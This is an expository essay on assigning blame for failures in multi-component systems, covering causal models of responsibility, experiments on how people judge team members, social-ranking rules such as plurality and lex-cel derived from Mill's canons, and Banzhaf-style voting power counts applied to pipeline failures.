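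To separate A from B, the model must include what happened between the command and the outcome. Halpern works through a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. A model that records only who threw has the same form as the "either" case, so he adds a variable for whether each rock hit the bottle. For the database, the extra variables record whether each command removed the data, and B's command can do so only if A's has not. If we hold fixed that B's command removed nothing and take away A's command, the database survives, so A's command is a cause. Taking away B's command changes nothing, whatever we hold fixed, because A's command has already removed the data.

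On Chockler and Halpern's measure, A then has a degree of responsibility of 1 and B has 0. They point out that the contingency behind A's score is strange. In the database case, B issues a valid command against an intact database and the command has no effect. If we exclude such situations, the closest remaining contingency is that B issues no command, and A's degree falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 0.

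The engineer can get these extra facts from the trace of the run if it records the effects of actions, but messages alone may not be enough. Du and Chen simulated accidents in a facility full of robots, modelled on 42 public accident reports. In one type of accident, two commands both take effect, and either would have been sufficient. In another, a lockout blocks the second command before it has any physical effect. The transcripts are identical, so any method that uses only the transcript must get one of the two wrong. Du and Chen measured error as the total distance between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.017 on the lockout type and 0.5 on the type where both commands took effect. Deleting one command at a time gave an error of 1.0 when both took effect, because the accident still happened after each deletion.

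Du and Chen's system, Audita, first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and then calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest. It made no errors on either type. Since the answer key uses the same definition of responsibility, the perfect score mainly shows that Audita computes what it is supposed to. The failure of the transcript-only methods does not depend on that definition in the same way, because two identical records cannot support different verdicts.

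Describing the failure more exactly, for instance as "the database is gone by 10:03", can avoid the need for the extra variables. Then only the combinations with A produce the failure, and leave-one-out identifies A. Lagnado and colleagues object to this approach in the marksmen example because it matters that the man died, not exactly how. Similarly, it usually matters that a database is gone, not exactly when. But if a backup was due at 10:04, the three minutes mattered, and the more exact description is the right one.

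B's score of 0 is also open to dispute. Heitzig and Hiller consider someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already thrown one. They hold the thrower fully responsible whether or not someone else threw first, because otherwise people could escape responsibility through luck. By that standard, B is as responsible as A. The order also hardly matters to an engineer who wants to prevent a recurrence, because if A is repaired and B is not, the database still disappears, only three minutes later.

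### How people judge members of a team

The formal measures are partly meant to match human judgement, and psychologists have tested how well they do. Besides pivotality, people seem to consider how much success depended on a person before anyone acted, which Lagnado and his co-authors call criticality. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* describes a council election in Kentucky that ended in a tie, with 669 votes each. One candidate's wife had not voted because he had told her that one vote wouldn't matter. Her vote would have been pivotal, although nobody had reason to think it critical beforehand.

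Lagnado and colleagues ran an online experiment to separate the two factors. The 40 participants judged players in a game show, where each player had to click on a moving dot a set number of times within a time limit. The teams varied in size and in which players had to succeed for the team to win. Participants first rated how critical player A was for the team's outcome. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a simple rule that gives 1 to a player whose success is necessary and splits 1 equally among players who can stand in for one another. Participants then saw the results of 36 games, in sets of four, and rated A's responsibility on a slider scored from 0 to 100.

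A's rating depended on both how critical A was and how many other changes were needed to make A pivotal. In one set of four games, A was equally critical throughout. A's average rating was 48 when two changes were needed, 58 when one was needed, and 82 and 90 in the two games where A was already pivotal. In another set, the researchers compared games that needed the same number of changes. When two were needed, A received 54 if A's success was necessary and 31 if another player could have stood in for A. When one was needed, A received 66 if A's success was necessary and 25 if two others could have stood in.

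A weighted combination of the criticality rule and Chockler and Halpern's degree had a correlation of 0.90 with the responsibility ratings, compared with 0.77 for the degree alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. But replacing the degree with a yes-or-no measure of whether a player was pivotal gave 0.89, so the overall fit is weak evidence that people use the exact formula. The better evidence is that players who were not pivotal still received substantial ratings, which a yes-or-no measure cannot explain.

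People even reversed the formal ranking of the "either" and "both" cases. If a team needs all four players to succeed, any one failure loses the game, so four failures give the loss four sufficient causes. If the team needs only one success, it loses only if all four players fail. When all four failed, Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns player A a responsibility of 1/4 in the first team and 1 in the second, but participants held A more responsible in the first. They apparently gave more weight to the first team's need for A's success than to the fact that A's failure made no difference to the result.

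The paper summarizes an earlier experiment by the same three researchers that is evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame. In one of its games, a team needed player D and either C or both A and B. Apart from D, this is the structure of the briefing pipeline, with C in the checker's place. Three players failed in both of the cases compared, but participants blamed A more when B was the one who succeeded than when C was. When B succeeded, only D's result had to change for A to become pivotal.

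Another game from that experiment exposed a gap in the measure. The team needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed, and all four failed. Making A, B or C pivotal takes two other changes, so the formula gives A and C the same degree, but participants blamed C more. Two changes can make A pivotal in only one way, by correcting C and D, but they can make C pivotal in two ways, by correcting D and either A or B. The formula depends only on the distance to the nearest contingency, not on how many contingencies are that close.

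These players all acted independently, and participants were judging people, so the results may not carry over to software. Lagnado and colleagues suggest further study of teams with chains of command. If the pattern does carry over, someone reading a failed run will tend to blame the component whose job was indispensable, even when correcting it would not have prevented the failure.

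## What is the plurality rule, and how does it follow from Mill's methods?

The plurality rule counts combinations, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. In the briefing pipeline, it selects C, which belongs to all three failing combinations, while R and W each belong to two.

The rule comes from research on the social ranking problem, which is how to rank individuals given only a ranking of the groups they form.

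### Ranking individuals by their groups

Haret, Khani and colleagues, in *Ceteris Paribus Majority for Social Ranking*, trace the problem to a 2017 paper by Stefano Moretti and Meltem Öztürk. In their example, two members of a scientific department are up for an award, and the committee can judge them only by a ranking of the department's research teams.

If each team had a score as well as a rank, the committee could use older tools from game theory. *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets* (Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti, 2017) points out that such scores are often guesswork. People can often tell that one team did better than another, but not by how much. The guesses matter because different scores can lead to different rankings of the individuals, even when they put the teams in the same order.

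*An Ordinal Banzhaf Index for Social Ranking* (2019) has a small example, which works equally well for failures. Suppose {1} has a severity of 4, {2,3} has 3, {2} has 2 and {1,3} has s, a number close to 1. The Banzhaf value is a component's average effect over all the combinations it could join. Whether it ranks component 1 above component 2 depends on the sign of

4 + s − 3 − 2 = s − 1.

If s is 1.01, component 1 comes first, and if s is 0.99, component 2 does. The order of the combinations is the same either way, so the verdict depends on a difference that nobody could measure reliably.

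Rules for social ranking therefore use only the order of the combinations. The combinations are grouped into classes by severity, starting with the worst failures. For a component x, x₁ is the number of combinations in the first class that contain x, x₂ is the same count for the second class, and so on. Three of these rules matter here.

- The plurality rule selects the components with the highest x₁. The name comes from elections in which the candidate with the most first places wins.
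- The lexicographic excellence solution, or lex-cel, also compares x₁ first. If two components tie, it compares x₂, then x₃, in the way a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter.
- The ordinal Banzhaf index looks at every combination without x and adds x to it. It scores +1 if the outcome gets worse, −1 if it gets better and 0 if it stays in the same class. The component with the highest total comes first. In a pass/fail table, every +1 or −1 is a swing.

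The pipeline shows how they differ. In the graded version, {C,R,W} scores 2, {C,R} and {C,W} score 1, and the rest score 0.

| Component | Plurality count, pass/fail | Plurality count, graded | Lex-cel counts, graded | Ordinal Banzhaf score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 1 | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| R | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |
| W | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |

Lex-cel and the ordinal Banzhaf index both pick C from the graded table. Plurality picks all three components, because the worst class now contains only the full run.

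The ordinal Banzhaf index ignores the size of each effect, and this can make it disagree with the Banzhaf value whatever those sizes are. The 2019 paper also gives a ranking for which every compatible set of scores gives component 1 a higher Banzhaf value than component 2, but the ordinal index puts component 2 first.

Haret and colleagues propose a rule that compares two individuals by swapping one for the other while the rest of the team stays the same, and favors whoever does better in more of these swaps. In the pipeline it picks C over R, since {C,W} fails and {R,W} passes, while {C} and {R} both pass. But the rule can produce a cycle. In the department example, researcher 3 beats researcher 2, researcher 2 beats researcher 1, and researcher 1 beats researcher 3, so nobody comes first. Plurality, lex-cel and the ordinal Banzhaf index can't produce a cycle, because each gives every individual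 a score or a list of counts before comparing anyone.

### Mill's canons as conditions on a rule

Suzuki and colleagues noticed that Mill's problem has the same form as the social ranking problem. They treat his "phenomenon" as successful cooperation, each "instance" as a coalition and each "circumstance" as an individual. A method for finding the cause then becomes a rule that takes a ranking of coalitions and returns a set of key individuals.

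To attribute a failure, we treat the failure as the "success" and rank the worst outcomes highest. The mathematics is the same whether the joint result is good or bad. Their main example is a harm, river pollution, and its table matches the pipeline's, with firm 1 in place of C.

Mill's canons become axioms, meaning conditions that a rule has to meet. Stating them requires deciding when the phenomenon "occurs" in a ranking with more than two classes, and Suzuki and colleagues try two readings.

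On the relative reading, one chooses a reference combination S₀, and the phenomenon occurs in every combination that is worse than S₀. This gives the following versions of the first two canons:

- Relative agreement: if the combinations worse than S₀ have exactly one component in common, the rule selects that component and no other.
- Relative difference: if every combination with x is worse than S₀ and no combination without x is, the rule selects x and no other.

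The fifth canon, concomitant variation, requires selecting x if adding x always makes the outcome worse, whatever the other components are. It needs no reference combination.

These conditions contradict each other. Suppose component x makes a mistake that adds two points of severity, component y makes a mistake that adds one point, and component z is harmless.

| Original components, with or without z | Severity |
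|---|---|
| x and y | 3 |
| x only | 2 |
| y only | 1 |
| neither | 0 |

If {y} is the reference combination, the combinations worse than it are exactly those that contain x, so relative difference requires the rule to select x alone. But adding y also makes every combination worse, from 2 to 3 with x and from 0 to 1 without it. Concomitant variation therefore requires the rule to select y as well, and no rule can satisfy both requirements. Relative agreement also conflicts with concomitant variation here, because x is the only component that all the combinations worse than {y} share.

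Suzuki and colleagues show that if relative agreement requires the rule only to include x, rather than to select x alone, it no longer conflicts with concomitant variation. This is because a rule that names every component every time satisfies both, but such a rule doesn't help find a cause.

They settle on a second reading, in which the phenomenon occurs only in the top class of combinations, here those with the worst failure. In the example, these are {x,y} and {x,y,z}, which share x and y, so the rule no longer has to select x alone and can select both x and y.

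This consistency requires discarding some information. In the graded pipeline, with {R,W} as the reference, the three combinations that score above 0 share only C, so relative agreement picks C. The top-class reading counts only {C,R,W}, so it loses the information that singled out C.

### The theorem

On the top-class reading, Mill's first canon becomes top-agreement, a rule that selects a component if it is the only one shared by all the combinations in the worst class. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this rule and add two conditions that do not come from Mill.

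- Strong top-agreement: if the combinations in the worst class have any components in common, the rule selects exactly those components.
- Downward monotonicity: if the rule selects x, and a combination without x becomes less severe while everything else keeps its order, the rule still selects x.
- Slide independence: move some, but not all, of the combinations in one class to another existing class. If x and y belong to equally many of the combinations that moved, the choice between x and y stays the same. This applies only if the rule selects at least one of the two before the move and at least one after it.

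The pollution example illustrates the last two. For downward monotonicity, suppose new evidence shows that firm 2's discharge is harmless by itself, while the other non-lethal combinations remain a hazard. Only {2} has moved down the ranking, so firm 1 is still liable if it was liable before.

To illustrate slide independence, suppose a change in the river lowers the lethal threshold. Firm 1 alone now kills the fish, and so do firms 2 and 3 together. These two new lethal combinations include firm 1 once and firm 2 once. If the rule previously held firm 1 liable and firm 2 not, and it still holds one of them liable, it must give the same verdict. The plurality rule does, because firm 1's count rises from 3 to 4 and firm 2's from 2 to 3.

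In this version of the river example, stopping any single firm would not save the fish, and no firm is part of every lethal combination. The leave-one-out test and the method of agreement therefore identify no firm, but the plurality rule still selects firm 1.

The theorem is that the plurality rule is the only rule that satisfies strong top-agreement, downward monotonicity and slide independence. Plurality satisfies strong top-agreement because any components that belong to every combination in the worst class have the highest possible count. It satisfies downward monotonicity because lowering a combination without x can't reduce x's count or raise any other component's. It satisfies slide independence because a slide that includes x and y equally often leaves the difference between their counts unchanged.

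It is harder to prove that no other rule meets the three conditions. The proof cancels combinations against each other until the method of agreement gives a result. For example, in the pipeline where the substitute checker cannot open the source documents, {R}, {W}, {R,W}, {C,R}, {C,W} and {C,R,W} all fail, and they have no component in common. R and W each belong to four of them, and C belongs to three. Suppose a rule meets the three conditions but selects C.

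1. {W} contains neither C nor R. Move it to the passing class. By downward monotonicity, the rule still selects C.
2. {C,W} contains C without R, and {R} contains R without C. Move this matched pair to the passing class too. Slide independence applies to the move, since it includes C once and R once.
3. {R,W}, {C,R} and {C,R,W} remain. R is the only component they all contain, so strong top-agreement requires the rule to select R alone.

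The rule selected C before step 2, but after step 2 it selects R and not C. This violates slide independence, which requires the choice between C and R to stay the same. So no such rule could have selected C.

The same argument works whenever x belongs to more of the worst combinations than y. We can pair each combination that contains y but not x with one that contains x but not y, and at least one combination with x but not y is left over. After we cancel these pairs, every remaining combination contains x and at least one lacks y, so the rule cannot have selected y.

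Suzuki and colleagues then show that the rule must select every component that ties for the highest count. In the example, R and W tie, and {R,W} is one of the failing combinations. The proof moves the other five failing combinations to the passing class. R and W each belong to three of these, so slide independence applies again. Only {R,W} remains in the failing class, and strong top-agreement then requires the rule to select both R and W. A rule that selected one of them in the original table must therefore have selected the other. If {R,W} is not initially in the worst class, the proof slides it there first.

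### Checking the canons by hand

Suzuki and colleagues also compare the three rules on the top-class versions of the other canons. Top-difference requires a rule to select x alone if the worst class consists of exactly the combinations that contain x. The joint method has a similar condition.

| Condition | Plurality | Lex-cel | Ordinal Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-agreement (first canon) | yes | yes | no |
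| Strong top-agreement | yes | no | no |
| Top-difference (second canon) | yes | yes | yes |
| Top joint method (third canon) | yes | yes | yes |
| Concomitant variation (fifth canon) | yes | no | yes |

The last row depends on the strict reading of the fifth canon given above, in which adding x must always make the outcome worse. The paper's formal definition requires only that adding x never make the outcome better, but the proofs use the strict version. Plurality fails the weaker version even in the pollution example. Adding a firm never makes the river safer there, so the rule would have to select all three firms, but it selects only firm 1.

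Plurality passes under the strict version. If adding x always makes the outcome worse, no combination without x can be in the worst class, because adding x to it would produce a worse outcome. Every combination in the worst class therefore contains x, so no component can have a higher count.

The "yes" for the ordinal Banzhaf index in that row differs from the paper's Proposition 3, which lists only the second and third canons for this index. The proposition's proof also includes the fifth, correctly, because a component that makes the outcome worse in every comparison gets +1 each time, which is the highest possible score.

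Lex-cel violates both strong top-agreement and concomitant variation in the example with severities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each row of that table stands for two combinations, one with z and one without, so the counts are (2, 2, 0, 0) for x and (2, 0, 2, 0) for y. Lex-cel therefore selects x alone, but both conditions require y as well. An engineer may still prefer lex-cel's answer, since x did twice as much damage as y.

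The ordinal Banzhaf index can fail top-agreement when mistakes offset each other. Suppose {x} is the worst combination, {y} and {y,z} come next, {x,y} and {x,y,z} are milder, and the rest are harmless. Top-agreement requires picking x, because only {x} is in the worst class. But adding x worsens the outcome only when x is alone, while it makes {y} and {y,z} milder and leaves {z} unchanged, so x scores 1 − 2 = −1. Adding y worsens the outcome three times and improves it once, so y scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the index picks y.

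Much of the table is less informative than it looks. Mill's method of difference needs only one pair of instances, whereas top-difference applies only when, across the whole table, the worst class consists of exactly the combinations that contain some component x. With three or more components, the formal joint method applies in exactly the same cases. In a pass/fail table, so does strict concomitant variation. All three then require only that a rule select a component that is necessary and sufficient for the failure, which any sensible rule would do.

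None of these three conditions applies to the pass/fail pipeline, because C alone does not make the run fail. They also don't apply to two firms that kill the fish only together, because neither firm alone puts the river in the worst class. Suzuki and colleagues use such a pair to illustrate the second canon and hold both firms equally responsible. Plurality also selects both firms, as strong top-agreement requires.

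The paper leaves out the fourth canon, the method of residues, because that method deals with several phenomena at once. To include it, Suzuki and colleagues suggest judging groups on several criteria, such as time and cost. In *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, Suzuki (2026) has since developed a theory for combining several rankings, though without returning to Mill. Suzuki considers three kinds of requirement for how the rankings should combine and proves that, under some natural conditions, any two of them conflict. A team that ranks failures once by cost and again by harm to customers should therefore not expect an obviously right way to merge the two rankings.

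### How much of the result comes from Mill?

Ordinary top-agreement is the closest match to Mill's first canon, which applies when the instances have only one circumstance in common. But if it replaced strong top-agreement in the theorem, plurality would no longer be the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, because lex-cel would satisfy them too.

So the case for plurality over lex-cel rests on the stronger version, strong top-agreement. When several circumstances remain, Mill says that they are the cause or contain it. Strong top-agreement keeps only the first possibility, that they are the cause, and selects all of them. Lex-cel always selects from among plurality's winners, which fits the second possibility, that they contain the cause. In the graded pipeline, plurality selects C, R and W and lex-cel selects only C, and both results are consistent with Mill's text.

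Slide independence is further from Mill, and the proof relies on it heavily. It could also have handled step 1 above, because {W} contains C and R equally often (zero times each), so a single slide could move {W} together with the matched pair. The argument against selecting C would then need only slide independence and strong top-agreement.

Slide independence makes a substantive assumption about how to weigh runs. In step 2, {R} cancels {C,W}, although R's mistake spoiled the briefing by itself in one run and C was accompanied by W in the other. One could reasonably treat the first run as stronger evidence against R than the second is against C, but slide independence gives them equal weight. It would also give equal weight to a run with one original component out of ten and a run with nine.

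Suzuki and colleagues describe an alternative called split-plurality, which accounts for the size of each combination. A combination of n components in the worst class adds 1/n to each member's score, so a lone component gets 1 and each member of a pair gets 1/2. Split-plurality satisfies strong top-agreement and downward monotonicity but not slide independence. If the worst class consists of {x}, {y}, {y,z} and {x,w}, x and y tie at 1.5. If {y} and {x,w} then move to a lower class, x has 1 and y has 1/2, but under plurality they remain tied. Anyone who thinks the size of a combination matters has a reason to reject slide independence and, with it, the theorem's argument for plurality.

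The later paper *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2026) characterizes plurality without Mill's methods, for rankings that may cover only some of the combinations. It uses five conditions. One requires that the result not depend on individuals' names, and another that it not depend on the identity or size of coalitions. A third requires that, in a ranking with two classes, anyone who belongs to a top coalition outranks anyone who belongs to none. A fourth, called tops-only, requires the result to depend only on the top class. This property follows from the other conditions in the theorem based on Mill, but here it is an explicit assumption.

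The fifth condition is about merging two sets of results. Suppose one engineer tests some combinations and a colleague tests others. They merge their rankings by putting the two worst classes together, then the two second-worst, and so on. If x is at least as much to blame as y under each ranking, the same must hold under the merged one. If x is also strictly more to blame under either ranking, it must be strictly more to blame under the merged one. Plurality satisfies this condition because merging the rankings adds their counts.

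Merging this way makes sense only if the worst failures in the two sets are about equally bad. Suppose instead that everything the first engineer saw was worse than anything the second saw. The first has only {x,y}, which leaves x and y tied, and the second has only {x}, which counts against x. The merged ranking puts {x,y} first and {x} second. Plurality uses only {x,y}, so x and y stay tied, whereas lex-cel also uses {x} and ranks x first.

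In *Social Ranking Manipulability for the CP-Majority, Banzhaf and Lexicographic Excellence Solutions*, Allouche, Escoffier and colleagues criticize lex-cel for using little of the available information and giving "quasi-dictatorial power" to the best-ranked coalitions. The criticism applies more strongly to plurality, which uses only the first class. Bernardi and colleagues, who invented lex-cel, write that it is probably not the best rule in every context, and they also describe a counterpart that starts from the bottom of the ranking.

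### When the rule says little

The theorem assumes a complete ranking. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) calls the exponential growth in the number of coalitions a major obstacle to using rules of this kind. An engineer with a partial table can still count, but the counts depend partly on which combinations were tested.

The theorem also has a gap when every combination ties. Slide independence concerns moving combinations between existing classes, so it has no effect when there is only one class. Strong top-agreement doesn't apply either, because the combinations have no component in common. A rule could name one arbitrary component in this case, follow plurality everywhere else and still satisfy all three conditions.

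This case is realistic. Suzuki and colleagues rank only non-empty coalitions, which leaves out the run where every component is replaced by a substitute. If three components each make a mistake that is enough to ruin the result, all seven remaining combinations fail and the ranking has a single class. This is the "either" case of overdetermination with one more component. Plurality selects all three. Adding the condition that a rule must treat interchangeable components alike makes that answer compulsory.

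A ranking without ties causes more trouble in practice, because the worst class then contains a single combination and plurality selects all of its members. Suppose the engineer measures the harm from each briefing in dollars. The full run costs $50,000, {C,R} costs $30,100, {C,W} costs $30,000, and the other combinations cost smaller amounts, all different. The full run is the worst combination, so the rule selects C, R and W equally, and the more precise measurement has made the answer less useful. Failure rates from repeated runs have the same effect, since two rates are rarely exactly equal.

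Lex-cel selects exactly one component when there are no ties. Here it ranks C first because C is in all three of the most expensive combinations. But it also ranks R above W because of a $100 difference that may be noise.

The engineer can make the plurality rule useful again by sorting the outcomes into broad classes, such as "unacceptable" and "acceptable", but the answer then depends on where the boundary lies. If unacceptable means a loss of $30,000 or more, three combinations are in the worst class and the rule selects C. If it means a loss of more than $30,000, only {C,R} and {C,R,W} are in the worst class, and the rule selects C and R. With the boundary at $40,000, only the full run is in the worst class, and the rule selects all three. The engineer should therefore fix the boundary before looking at the results.

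## Is counting failing combinations the same as counting pivotal components?

The plurality rule gives a component one point for every failing combination that contains it, even if the component made no difference there. In the briefing pipeline, R gets a point for {C,R,W}, although that run would still fail with a substitute for R. A count of pivotal components gives R a point only where changing R alone changes the outcome. Both counts still rank the components of a complete pass/fail table in the same order, as long as no original component turns a failing run into a passing one.

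### Swings and the study of voting

A component's Banzhaf count is its number of swings, which are cases where changing that component alone changes the outcome. An engineer can find C's swings by adding the original C to each of the four combinations without it. The run with only substitutes still passes, but {R}, {W} and {R,W} all become failures, so C has three swings. R has one, from {C} to {C,R}, and W has one, from {C} to {C,W}.

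The count comes from research on voting, where a voter has a swing if a bill passes with that voter's support and fails without it. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two of them form a majority, so all three have the same number of swings despite their unequal shares.

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes how researchers invented this measure several times. Lionel Penrose, who mainly studied genetics and psychiatry, published it in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind, but it was largely forgotten. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented it in 1965, after the US Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should be as nearly equal in worth as possible. He counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result by switching sides. James Coleman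 proposed closely related measures in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work.

Coleman distinguished the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about, and the distinction is useful for failures too. Replacing C repairs all three failing combinations, while replacing R repairs only one. Putting the original C into the five passing combinations makes three of them fail, while putting in the original R makes one fail. W has the same figures as R.

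### Why the two rankings agree

Let T be the number of failing combinations and m(i) the membership count of component i, the number of failing combinations that contain it. Pair each combination without i with the same combination plus i. Every combination then belongs to exactly one pair, and there are four kinds of pair:

- Both runs pass. The pair contains no failure and no swing.
- Both runs fail. The pair adds one failing combination with i and one without it, and again there is no swing.
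- Only the run with i fails. This is a swing towards failure, and it adds one failing combination with i.
- Only the run without i fails. This is a swing away from failure, and it adds one failing combination without i.

The failing combinations with i therefore outnumber those without i by the number of swings towards failure minus the number away from it. Since m(i) failing combinations contain i and T − m(i) do not,

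swings towards failure − swings away from failure = m(i) − (T − m(i)) = 2m(i) − T.

T is the same for every component, so the component with the most memberships also has the highest net number of swings. The formula assumes that the run with only substitutes passes. If that run fails, T has to count it, which lowers every score by one and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The table below applies the formula to the briefing pipeline and to the "either" case of overdetermination, with an irrelevant third component added.

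| Case | Component | Membership count m | 2m − T | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing pipeline, T = 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | R | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | W | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Either" case, T = 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | 3 (irrelevant) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Napel states the same identity for voters. Penrose stated a version of it in terms of success, without proof. If everyone votes at random, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the voter's chance of being decisive. Felsenthal and Machover report that Dubey and Shapley proved this 33 years later, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). By then the political scientist Douglas Rae had published a measure of how often a voter agrees with the outcome, and Dubey and Shapley remarked that for several years nobody had noticed that it was "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise".

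Penrose's version helps explain what the count measures in a failure table. Suppose someone has to guess the outcome of each run in the pipeline and knows only whether C is the original. Guessing "fail" when it is and "pass" when it isn't gives the right answer for seven of the eight combinations, all except {C}. Guessing from R in the same way gives the right answer for five. If guessing from a component were right for all eight, that component would be necessary and sufficient for the failure, which is the strictest form of cause that Mackie considers. Both counts therefore rank components by how close they come to being necessary and sufficient.

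Lex-cel also agrees with plurality here, because counts among the passes can never break a tie among the failures. Every component belongs to exactly half of all 2ⁿ combinations, so, as *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* notes, its count in the second of two classes is 2ⁿ⁻¹ minus its count in the first. In the pipeline, the counts among failures and passes are (3, 1) for C and (2, 2) for both R and W.

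### Counting from a shorter list

If putting an original component back never repairs a run, the engineer needs to record only the minimal failing combinations, those that pass once any one of their components is replaced. In the pipeline these are {C,R} and {C,W}. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* derives the membership counts from such a list by adding up the combinations that contain each minimal one and correcting for overlap. Two combinations contain {C,R} and two contain {C,W}, but both pairs include the full run, so C's count is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. R's count includes only those combinations that also contain R, so it is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

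Counting only the minimal failing combinations that contain each component can rank components differently from counting swings, although both counts give an irrelevant component zero. By Felsenthal and Machover's account, Luther Martin, a delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, measured the power of the states in roughly the first way. Suppose five components make errors that cost $35,000 for the first, $20,000 for the second and $15,000 each for the other three, and the run fails if the total exceeds $50,000. The $20,000 component belongs to two minimal failing combinations and has five swings, while each $15,000 component belongs to three and has three swings. Counting all failing combinations, minimal or not, gives 9 for the $20,000 component and 8 for each $15,000 component, which is the same order as the swings.

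### Why neither count is a share of the blame

The irrelevant component in the table belongs to three of the six failing combinations. An irrelevant component always belongs to exactly half of them, because replacing it never changes the outcome, so the failing combinations come in pairs, one with it and one without it. Its membership count is therefore T/2 and its Banzhaf count is 0.

The Council of the European Economic Community had a member in this position. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with 12 votes needed for a decision. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never turn 11 into 12. Each of the three large countries had 10 swings, Belgium and the Netherlands had 6 each, and Luxembourg had none. But Luxembourg belonged to 7 of the 14 winning coalitions,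 and dividing power in proportion to these memberships would have given it a ninth of the total.

The error grows with the number of irrelevant components. If the "either" case had ten irrelevant components instead of one, each would belong to half of the failing combinations, and components 1 and 2 would each belong to two thirds. Dividing the blame in proportion to memberships would then assign 79 per cent of it to components that had no effect, although the ranking would still be correct.

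Counting swings avoids this error, but converting the counts to percentages causes another. Felsenthal and Machover criticize the common practice of scaling Banzhaf counts so that they add up to one, and admit they once did it themselves. One of their voting examples also applies to a pipeline of four components. If the pipeline fails whenever components 1, 2 and 3 are all original, component 1 has two swings, a third of all swings. If it fails whenever any three of the four are original, component 1 has three swings, but only a quarter of the total. Component 1 is pivotal more often in the second pipeline, but its percentage is lower because the components have more swings in total.

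### When one mistake hides another

So far every swing has been towards failure. A swing away from failure occurs when an original component repairs a run, which can happen if its mistake cancels another component's.

In the earlier example, R overstates a cost by $5 million and W understates it by the same amount. This version adds an editor, E, who raises the cost by $5 million. There is no checker, and the run fails if the final figure is wrong.

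| Original components | Error in the final figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | pass |
| {R} | +$5 million | fail |
| {W} | −$5 million | fail |
| {E} | +$5 million | fail |
| {R,W} | 0 | pass |
| {W,E} | 0 | pass |
| {R,E} | +$10 million | fail |
| {R,W,E} | +$5 million | fail |

Each component has three swings, so a Banzhaf count that ignores direction ranks them equally. But R and E each have two swings towards failure and one away from it, while W has one towards failure and two away. The net scores are therefore 1 for R, 1 for E and −1 for W. Each equals twice the component's membership count (3, 3 and 2 respectively) minus T, which is 5. So with masking, plurality agrees with the net count but can disagree with the total count.

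W's negative score means that its mistake prevents more failures than it causes, and replacing W alone would double the error in the full run. W is still faulty, since {W} fails. Replacing R alone would correct the figure without solving the problem, because two remaining mistakes would cancel in this run but might not in the next briefing. The engineer should keep swings towards and away from failure in separate columns, because a component with two of each has the same net score as one that never changes the outcome.

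The original component may also be better than its substitute. Suppose the original checker C can correct only one error and its substitute corrects none. Then the failing combinations are {R}, {W}, {R,W} and {C,R,W}. C, R and W have two swings each, but both of C's are away from failure, so its net score is −2, compared with 2 for R and W. A clearly negative score is therefore a reason to check the component's reference version before drawing conclusions about the original.

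On a pass/fail table, the ordinal Banzhaf index equals this net score, 2m(i) − T, if the index includes the run with only substitutes. Suzuki and colleagues leave that run out, which removes its comparison with {i}. Any component that makes a run fail by itself therefore scores one point less, so components 1 and 2 in the "either" case drop from 2 to 1.

This cannot reverse the order of two components, because a difference of one membership is worth two points, but it can break a tie. If {x} and {y,z} are the only failing combinations, each component belongs to one of them, so plurality selects all three. Without the empty combination, x scores −1 and the others score 0, so x comes last because it can cause a failure by itself. Ties can break this way only when there are swings away from failure. If there are none, every combination containing a component that fails by itself also fails.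 Such a component belongs to half of all combinations, which is the maximum, so any component that ties with it must also fail by itself.

### Graded, missing and repeated runs

With more than two grades of severity, the identity holds separately at each boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, but different components can rank highest at different boundaries. Suppose component P proposes a payment to the wrong account, K fails to stop it, and L sends the customer a confusing letter. The misdirected payment has a severity of 3, with or without the letter, and the letter alone has a severity of 1.

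| What counts as failure | Membership counts (P, K, L) | Net swings (P, K, L) |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Severity 3 only | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 0 |

Both counts pick L if any harm is a failure, and both pick P and K if only the misdirected payment is. On the graded table, plurality counts only failures in the worst class and picks P and K. The ordinal Banzhaf index scores every worsening as 1 and picks L, which gets 3 while P and K get 2 each. Adding up the changes in severity instead gives P and K 5 each and L 3, but L would win if the misdirected payment had a severity below 2.

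This dependence on the size of the numbers can't arise with only two grades. Doignon et al. (2022) note in *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* that the numbers chosen for the two grades don't affect the ranking given by any linear index, such as the Banzhaf or Shapley value.

*Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) gives a parliamentary example with three grades: a coalition can pass a bill through both houses, through the lower house only, or not at all. Any two of the three parties control the lower house, so the parties tie at the boundary between the two lower grades. Controlling both houses requires parties 1 and 3 together, so party 2 has no swings at the higher boundary, and lex-cel ranks it last.

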